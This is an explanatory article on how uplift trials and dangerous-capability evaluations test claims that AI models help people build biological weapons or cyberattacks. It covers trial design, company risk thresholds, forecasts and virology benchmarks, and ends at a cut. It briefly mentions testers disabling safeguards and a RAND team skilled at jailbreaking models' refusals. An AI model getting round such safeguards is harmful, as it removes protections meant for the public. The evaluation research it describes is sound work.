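# Uplift trials and dangerous-capability evaluations as partial tests of AI misuse claims

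## What uplift trials and capability evaluations measure

Governments, AI companies and research groups use uplift trials and dangerous-capability evaluations to check misuse claims, meaning claims that access to an AI model will help people cause serious deliberate harm, most often with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares their results. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model itself can do on tasks relevant to such harm. The models are mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some now work as agents, carrying out many steps by themselves with software tools.

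Randomised trials come from medicine, where they compare patients who receive a drug with patients who do not. Researchers testing AI misuse cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon and count how many succeed. Each test therefore covers only some of the steps between asking a chatbot a question and carrying out an attack, and the researchers have to rely on argument for the rest.

### From dangerous knowledge to a comparison

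OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) contains a typical misuse claim: a malicious actor might use a capable model to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol, troubleshoot experiments, or even run some of them in a laboratory that customers operate remotely.

The easiest evidence to gather for an AI misuse claim is a transcript in which a model answers a dangerous question correctly. The transcript establishes that the model has the information, but not that harm has become more likely. The same information may be on a public website. The user may not know what to ask, or may be unable to tell a right answer from a confident wrong one. Someone also still has to do the laboratory work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A first attempt may therefore fail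 even with accurate instructions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos, starts from the view that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge in biology.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus less on whether a model ever emits dangerous content and more on whether it increases the harm its users can do. They want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. By this definition, a model that can supply many dangerous facts gives no uplift if a search engine would help the same person equally well.

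*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several competing senses of "uplift". Some researchers count any gain in human performance, including in ordinary office work, while others reserve the term for help to bad actors. OpenAI has at times used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The word also implies improvement, but the measured effect of AI on a task can be zero, or negative if the model misleads people.

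Most uplift trials also cover only known threats. OpenAI distinguished between giving more people access to existing dangerous methods and helping them invent new ones, and chose to test access.

### Difference and ratio

Suppose 100 people attempt a task with the internet alone and 5 succeed. Another 100 attempt it with the internet and an AI model, and 10 succeed. Researchers can state the uplift as a difference of 5 percentage points (10% − 5%) or as a ratio of 2 (10% ÷ 5%). Both describe the same result, but "twice the success rate" sounds much more alarming than "five more successes in every hundred attempts".

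The difference can be used to estimate how many additional successes to expect from a given number of attempts. The ratio alone doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 5 to 10 in 100,000 is also a doubling, and would add one success in every 20,000 attempts.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio U = HAI / H, the performance of humans with AI divided by the performance of humans alone. A value of 1 means no change. They value it because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks. This works for success rates, but less well for the graded scores that many studies use. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 10 has a ratio of 2, but if the scale is relabeled 0 to 9, the same rise is from 1 to 3, a ratio of 3.

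If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable, and they would give it the closest scrutiny. But the flag can also appear by chance. If the true success rate without AI is 1 in 100, a group of 100 people will contain no successes about 37% of the time.

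### The kinds of test, from cheapest to most realistic

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score models, and they can easily rerun it on each new model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes the institute's range of methods, including open-ended questions on experiment design and laboratory technique, longer tasks such as writing a protocol, and "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a flaw in a program to find hidden text. A benchmark leaves out the user, so a high score does not show that a novice could get the answer from the model or act on it.

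In a planning study, people write out how they would carry out an attack, or answer questions about its stages, and experts grade what they write. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon staff and outside specialists, describes one such design. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. One group planned with only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on one day and revised with it the next. The design measures how much the model helps people create a plan from nothing and how much it helps them improve an existing plan. The second measurement is weaker because no group revised its plans without the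 model, so another day's work could by itself account for part of any improvement. Planning studies do not test execution, so the graders' estimates of how likely a plan is to succeed go unchecked.

In a hands-on trial, participants work with laboratory equipment, as they did in the 2025 Active Site trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For safety and ethical reasons, they work on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that performance on a stand-in should predict performance on similar tasks well enough to account for more than a quarter of the variation in results before anyone extends the finding further. Applying the finding to the dangerous task itself is still an extrapolation. Hands-on trials also leave out much of what misuse would require beyond the laboratory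 work, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention.

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically because they already happen on computers. A cyber range is a simulated computer network with deliberate weaknesses that a model or a person tries to attack. It can test a whole sequence of steps, from the first break-in to the final target, while a capture-the-flag puzzle usually tests only one. But it leaves out much of the clutter of a working organisation's network, and often the staff who would notice the intruder and respond.

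Observed incidents are the most realistic evidence, since the attackers and victims are real. But they provide no comparison, because nobody can watch the same attacker attempt the same attack without AI. This evidence also comes only after the damage is done, and it over-represents attackers who get caught. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), the report on the RAND cyber trial, recommends a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity.

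Red-teaming is hard to place on this scale. Experts try by any means to get harmful output from a model, and they are good at finding out what is possible. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the exercise usually ends when the harmful text appears. It also seldom includes a comparison group that works without the model.

A large trial with people can take months, and each new model needs new participants, so trials can't keep up with changes in models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating uplift (U) from benchmark scores with a regression, U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + …, in which each BM is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is the weight given to that score, estimated from past trials. Researchers would then save human trials for spot checks and for models with a worrying forecast. But there is little data for fitting the regression, because each trial of one model on one task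 yields a single value of U, and there are few trials.

### How a trial isolates the effect of AI

Researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI, so the two groups differ only by chance in talent, experience and motivation. The researchers can then calculate how large a gap in results chance would plausibly produce. If people chose for themselves whether to use AI, the more skilled or more eager might choose it, and their better results would not show that the model had helped.

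The control arm is the group in a trial that works without AI. It normally has internet access, because a would-be attacker already has it and a control arm without it would exaggerate the uplift. But it is becoming hard to keep AI out of the control arm. Search engines now build AI into their results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that this exposes the control arm to AI as well. Participants can also ask a chatbot at home, whereas control patients in a drug trial would struggle to get the drug. This contamination tends to make a useful model look less useful than it is.

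For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and collected their remedies for cheating. Some researchers hand out restricted laptops or block AI sites on the network. Others offer an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty and the researchers drop their data. But after participants are dropped, the remaining groups are no longer quite the ones formed by random assignment.

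Deciding what the control arm should have is harder. If older chatbots are already widely available, a comparison with the internet alone overstates what one new release adds. If the control arm gets last year's chatbot, each release may show a small uplift while the total keeps growing, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. Both comparisons are valid, but the first measures what AI as a whole has changed, while the second measures what one particular model changes.

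Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish participants who worked productively with the model from those who copied its answer.

Pre-registration means that, before collecting any data, researchers deposit a dated plan stating the main outcome, the number of participants and the analysis. A trial may record dozens of outcomes, and some will favour AI by chance. Pre-registration stops the researchers from picking one of those afterwards and presenting it as their original question. In misuse research the plan may be sensitive, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes keep a restricted register. The report on the Los Alamos pilot, however, argues that formal hypothesis testing and statistical power (the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists) make little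 sense for uplift studies, because regulators do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. It argues that a rich description of how AI helped is worth more. This argument is reasonable for small pilots but less persuasive where a company has tied a release decision to a threshold, as several have.

Blinding means keeping people in a trial unaware of who belongs to which group. Patients in a drug trial can be blinded with a placebo, but people chatting with an AI model know they are using one, and their expectations of it may lead them to work harder or give up sooner. Graders can still be blinded. OpenAI's graders did not see whether an answer came from someone with the model or someone with a search engine, although a practised reader may recognise a chatbot's prose.

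Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools and practice. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI taught its participants how to question the model before they began. For agents, elicitation includes building the software through which the model uses tools, and UK AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities. How much elicitation a test needs depends on the question it is meant to answer. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues distinguished how well people use AI for a task today from how well they would use it some years after a model's release, once they had become better at it. A trial with untrained novices measures only how well people use AI today.

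Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Testers often switch them off, because a low score with safeguards on may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it refused, and an attacker may be able to get around a refusal. Users of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, can also try to remove the refusals. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or absent safeguards to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is the US government body that tests advanced models. A trial run this way measures how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, and a separate test has to measure how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's study, the experts had a version without refusals while the students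 had the ordinary one, so any contrast between the two groups reflects the difference in models as well as in training.

### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

The companies that build the models run many of these tests before release and publish summaries of some of the results. Non-profit groups such as RAND and Active Site run others. Britain and the United States also have specialised government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI respectively. UK AISI dates from 2023 and had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its trends report. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of allied institutes.

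By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the text was still unreleased.

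The results inform decisions about releasing and safeguarding models. The large developers have published safety frameworks that tie a model's release, or the strength of its safeguards, to risk thresholds. Amazon used the findings of the planning study by Gupta and colleagues to decide on protective measures and deployment. Evaluations also have a role in law. As Paskov and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires them for the most advanced models, and California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

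The thresholds are mostly defined in words rather than numbers. OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic has committed to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people deploy biological weapons. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it did not know how much additional access to information would be dangerous.

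## Stating a misuse claim so that a test can count against it

No experiment can count against the bare warning that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. If a trial finds that novices gain nothing from a model, someone who believes the warning can reply that the danger comes from trained biologists or from next year's models. To test the warning, researchers have to restate it as a claim that specifies an actor, a task, a comparison, a model, a date and a size of effect.

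### The parts of a testable claim

In the Active Site trial by Hong and colleagues, the actor was a person with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. The task was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus within 39 four-hour sessions. The trial compared using the internet without AI to using the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety filters. It ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The researchers assumed that AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

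The choice of actor is the most disputed part of a misuse claim. Novices far outnumber trained biologists, so if the same tiny fraction of each group wants to kill, most would-be attackers are novices. But known attackers have often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had trained scientists among its members, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Models will probably be able to help trained people with narrower problems before they can guide a novice through months of laboratory work, so a null result for novices is weak evidence that a model can't help trained people.

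One of the trial's researchers accepts this limit in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial directly tested only whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

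The size of effect can also mean either the rise that researchers expect or the rise that would justify action. The figures for the Active Site trial were expected rises. Even if a trial detects the expected effect, people may still disagree about whether an effect of that size is dangerous.

Researchers sometimes have to change part of the claim after work has begun. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They did so before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have picked the new figure to favour one group.

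### Why the Iraq claims were easier to check

The claim before the 2003 war that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons was about the present, so it could be checked by searching the country. The US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 judged that Iraq had probably stocked at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents, and possibly as much as 500. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions, and it judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

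In the same report, the team judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. It could not settle that by searching warehouses, and it relied heavily on interviews with Hussein and his former officials.

AI misuse claims are closer to this judgement about intentions than to the claim about stockpiles. They are conditional predictions that someone who wants to cause mass harm becomes more likely to succeed if they get access to a model. Researchers can test part of such a prediction with a harmless stand-in, but they cannot test whether anyone will attempt to cause mass harm.

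### The chain from attempt to harm

An attack has to pass through several links. Someone must attempt it, acquire the materials and equipment, produce a working weapon, and use it without being stopped. The expected number of successful attacks is

expected successes = N × p(acquisition) × p(production) × p(use)

where N is the number of attempts and each p is the share of people who complete that link, among those who completed the links before it.

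The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the formula and are not estimates of real risk.

| Invented case | Attempts | Acquisition | Production | Use | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 50% | 4 |
| AI cuts failures at acquisition to a fifth | 1,000 | 96% | 1% | 50% | 4.8 |
| AI doubles success at production | 1,000 | 80% | 2% | 50% | 8 |

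In the second row, people become five times less likely to fail at the easy link, and the total rises by only a fifth. In the third row, the success rate at the hardest link doubles, and so does the total. A fivefold rise in the success rate at any link would multiply the total by five, but this is impossible at an easy link, because a rate of 80% can rise by a factor of 1.25 at most. A fivefold gain at an easy link must therefore be measured in something else, such as speed, accuracy or the number of failures.

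*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone on biology tasks done on a computer. That figure can't go directly into the formula, because accuracy on such tasks is not the success rate at any link. The Active Site trial, which tested the laboratory work itself, found no significant difference.

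The production link itself has several steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the trial's low overall success rate by noting that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. This is true only if each rate is measured among people who completed the earlier tasks. In the internet group, 55% of all participants succeeded at cell culture, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. Multiplying these gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three, more than five times as many. Participants could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, so the 12% already reflects failures at cell culture. People who are good at one laboratory task are also likely to be good at the next. Multiplying overall rates from separate studies repeats this mistake and will usually understate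 the danger.

Laboratory trials mainly test production. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, although they had to pick the ones they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about whether participants could have set up a laboratory themselves. Participants also did not combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. No ethics board would approve a trial that tested use by releasing a pathogen.

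No trial measures intent, because researchers assign participants to attempt the task and so fix N in advance. If AI makes an attack look easier and tempts more people to try, N rises, but a trial would not detect the increase. Estimates of N have to come from past attacks, police work and intelligence, and they are poor. Because N multiplies everything else in the formula, a tenfold error in N has the same effect on the total as a tenfold error at the production stage.

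### How the companies word their thresholds

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The capability thresholds in these policies are misuse claims of a sort, because they describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. The table breaks down four of these thresholds, two from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and two from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

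| Threshold | Actor | Task | Compared with | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | Not stated | "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
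| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | "meaningful" assistance |
| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" (one of two routes) | The model by itself | Find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them | Not needed | "many" hardened critical systems |

OpenAI's biology threshold comes closest to the design of an uplift trial. It uses a fixed 2021 baseline, which avoids the "boiling frog" problem of a baseline that moves with each release. Researchers can't give a control arm the internet of 2021, but they can block AI tools, as Active Site did. Even so, two teams could agree that a model had raised the success rate from 5% to 10% and still disagree about whether its assistance was "meaningful". This is in tension with OpenAI's own rule that it tracks a risk in this way only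 if evaluations can measure capabilities closely tied to the harm.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is harder to test, because it covers deploying a weapon as well as obtaining or creating one. Even if a trial found a large uplift in the laboratory, claims about deployment would still rest on argument rather than test results. Testers would also have to decide for themselves what to compare the results with.

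In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind. The threshold is now unusually specific, in that the weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and the model must replace a specialist who is one of a small number in the world ("e.g., hundreds"). It is still hard to test, because a direct trial would need whole teams of researchers, some with the model and others with a world-class specialist, all working on a harmless design problem.

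Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But its threshold for automated AI research includes a number. One way for a model to meet that threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. A weapons threshold could take the same form, for example a doubling of novices' success rate on a named laboratory task.

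Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the biology threshold if it could help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale in a set of reference scenarios. "Expected harm" depends on the whole chain, including how many people try and how many die, so a trial can supply only one or two of the quantities needed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, also has a lower set of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and protective measures once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. Testers therefore need a measurable definition of "significant" as well as of "critical".

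Testing a model against OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks requires no human control arm, because the threshold concerns what the model can do alone. It covers zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met this threshold. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and had turned them into working attacks.

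This is strong evidence, and if Astra had found nothing, the result would have counted against the claim. But a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI had to rely on its own judgement to get from those two to "many".

The wording of thresholds also changes often. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July. Anyone who claims that a model has crossed a threshold needs to name the version, because a later edit could otherwise turn a failed prediction into a correct one.

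### Forecasts made before the results

Forecasts collected before the results were in gave the Active Site trial a further safeguard against reinterpretation after the fact. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while the trial was still running. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the resulting survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

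| Forecasters | Internet alone (median) | Internet and AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the result, mostly because they misjudged how novices would perform, not how much AI would help. Their two medians are 10 points apart and the superforecasters' are 8 points apart, so the groups expected similar gains from AI but disagreed about how hard the laboratory work would be for novices. With so few people in each group, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

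Without these records, people on either side could have said they had expected the result all along. The forecasts show that most respondents expected AI to help a good deal, so the result gave them a reason to change their minds. The METR post makes the same point and adds that the trial measured a baseline for novices, which had been a major point of disagreement.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They made much larger cuts to their forecasts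 of whether novices could carry out a full virus-building protocol, as you would expect if they think laboratory skill is one of several things needed to cause such an outbreak.

The forecasters then said how a future result would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only about double the forecast risk, presumably in part because the estimate includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. These conditional forecasts are arguably the most useful part of the study, because they commit people to an interpretation before the result is known.

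The outbreak forecasts are nearly impossible to check, because a 2028 without such an outbreak would be expected whether the risk was 0.3% or 3%. The forecasts of trial results can be checked much sooner. The median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### Who has to prove what

Even a carefully worded claim can get an inconclusive test result, and what happens next depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The developer is free to release the model if those warning of misuse must show that it is dangerous, but has to withhold it or release it only with stronger safeguards if the developer must show that it is safe enough.

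One reason to put the burden of proof on those who warn of misuse is that acting on a false alarm does harm. Filters that block dangerous biology questions also block some legitimate ones, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work. Another reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. The presidential commission that examined the American intelligence failure over Iraq reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect required evidence that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had little chance of meeting that standard because it had destroyed its chemical stockpile without inspectors present and could not fully document the destruction.

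On the other hand, developers have the model, the test results and the money to run more tests, while outsiders often see only a summary. Proof of danger may also come too late, since four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry accordingly place the burden on developers. Under them, a developer whose model crosses the threshold for known weapons should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further in one respect. It would require structured safety documentation before certain kinds of frontier training continue, not only before release.

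These commitments are weaker than they look. Anthropic describes its standard as a recommendation that it cannot promise to follow alone while competitors ignore it. Its first policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Someone must also judge whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

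The METR post separates the decision about when companies should start building safeguards from the decision about when those safeguards must work reliably. It argues that companies should start before any trial has shown a need for safeguards, because they take months to develop. OpenAI acted on this kind of reasoning in August 2026, when it paused some internal work on Astra only because it could not rule out the Critical threshold. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it activated stronger protections for a model without establishing that the model required them.

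How much evidence to demand before release also depends on whether the release can be undone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial turns out badly, and according to the METR post, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence beforehand.

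Proving a negative is also less difficult here than it was for Iraq, if the claim is narrow enough. Nobody can show that a model will never contribute to an attack, but a developer could be asked to show that a given model raises novices' success rate on a named task by less than, say, 10 percentage points compared with using the internet alone. A large enough trial could establish or refute that claim.

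## Biology tests done on a computer

Most tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons take place entirely on a computer, as benchmarks or planning studies. They provide evidence about whether a model can supply the knowledge an attacker needs and whether people can turn that knowledge into a plan.

### How the grading works

In an ordinary multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing is right a quarter of the time. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that writes several of the most widely used tests, makes guessing less likely to succeed. Many of its questions list several statements, and the model or person must pick every true statement and no false one. Random guessing on a list of five statements would succeed about once in 32 questions.

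This strict rule can make modest improvements look large. Someone with a 60% chance of judging each of five statements correctly, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If that chance rises to 80%, they get it right 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The score roughly quadruples, although accuracy on each statement rises by only a third.

Graders need a rubric to score open-ended questions, meaning a list of points that earn or lose marks. In World Class Biology, a SecureBio test of 96 questions on rare expert knowledge, the rubric lists what an answer must include and what it must leave out. Other tests require AI agents to produce something that works, such as code for a laboratory robot.

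Refusals make scores in all of these formats harder to interpret. If testers count a refused question as zero, the score can understate what the model knows. If they drop it, the score covers only the questions the model answered, which may be easier or harder than the rest. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and its score on those it answered was higher than that of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

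### Two studies from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, was the first study to compare attack planning with and without a model. Twelve teams of three researchers posed as attackers in four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others each also had one of two unnamed models available in summer 2023, LLM A or LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

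Four biology experts and four security experts graded the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan alone, discussed it at a two-day meeting and then scored it again. The final measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores, √(biology × operations), which penalises a plan that is strong in one area and weak in the other. One team with LLM A scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

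| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score on the graders' scale. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully assist with planning a biological attack.

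The evidence is too thin for such a broad conclusion. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet, so the exercise partly measured safeguards. Who was on a team also seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with a model, to the third scenario. Two had little experience of biology or AI, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. The other team was skilled at jailbreaking, or getting around a model's refusals, and its plan ranked first with a score of 5.24. That score is not quite comparable with the others, because only four experts graded the plan and they skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, the team also seems to have owed its good biology score to careful reading of academic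 papers, not to the model.

OpenAI published a larger study in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks about different agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes.

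Graders marked the answers out of 10 for accuracy, and a participant who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, but without that correction at least one of the accuracy gains would have been.

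Some of the gain in completeness may come from writing style. Models write long, detailed answers, while a person using a search engine may find a detail and not bother to record it. OpenAI also found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were easier to get online than it had expected, which gave the control arm a strong starting point. It concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information.

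Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both studies had too many limitations to be conclusive. Models have improved so much since then that both studies are now mainly of historical interest. RAND itself published a very different assessment a year later, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Like transcripts of dangerous answers, these examples do not measure uplift.

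### The Virology Capabilities Test

Models were already outscoring experts on tests of theory. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and other fields, while human experts scored 60%. A sceptic could reply that a lack of textbook knowledge is not what stops people from making weapons.

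Benchmarks about laboratory procedure were open to a different objection. One of them, ProtocolQA, tested whether models could find artificial errors inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Götting and colleagues designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025, to be closer to practical work. Its 322 questions are about what to do when virology experiments go wrong, and many include an image. The question writers aimed for answers that people could not find online and left out overtly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them in those areas.

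The result weakened the argument that models know only what is in textbooks. But each VCT question includes a description of the problem written by someone who knows which details matter. A novice in a laboratory would first have to notice that something had gone wrong, then choose what to tell the model or photograph for it. The comparison with experts is also somewhat artificial, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

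Models have since increased their lead over experts on the VCT. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested before, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had also outscored every expert. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the same year, scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's safety evaluations.

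A model that scores near 50% on such a strictly marked test still has plenty of room to improve. But once a model has beaten every expert, evaluators can no longer tell from its rank among them whether the next model is more dangerous. Ho and Berg also think that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because test questions almost never capture the complications of real work.

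### Novices, experts and models on the same questions

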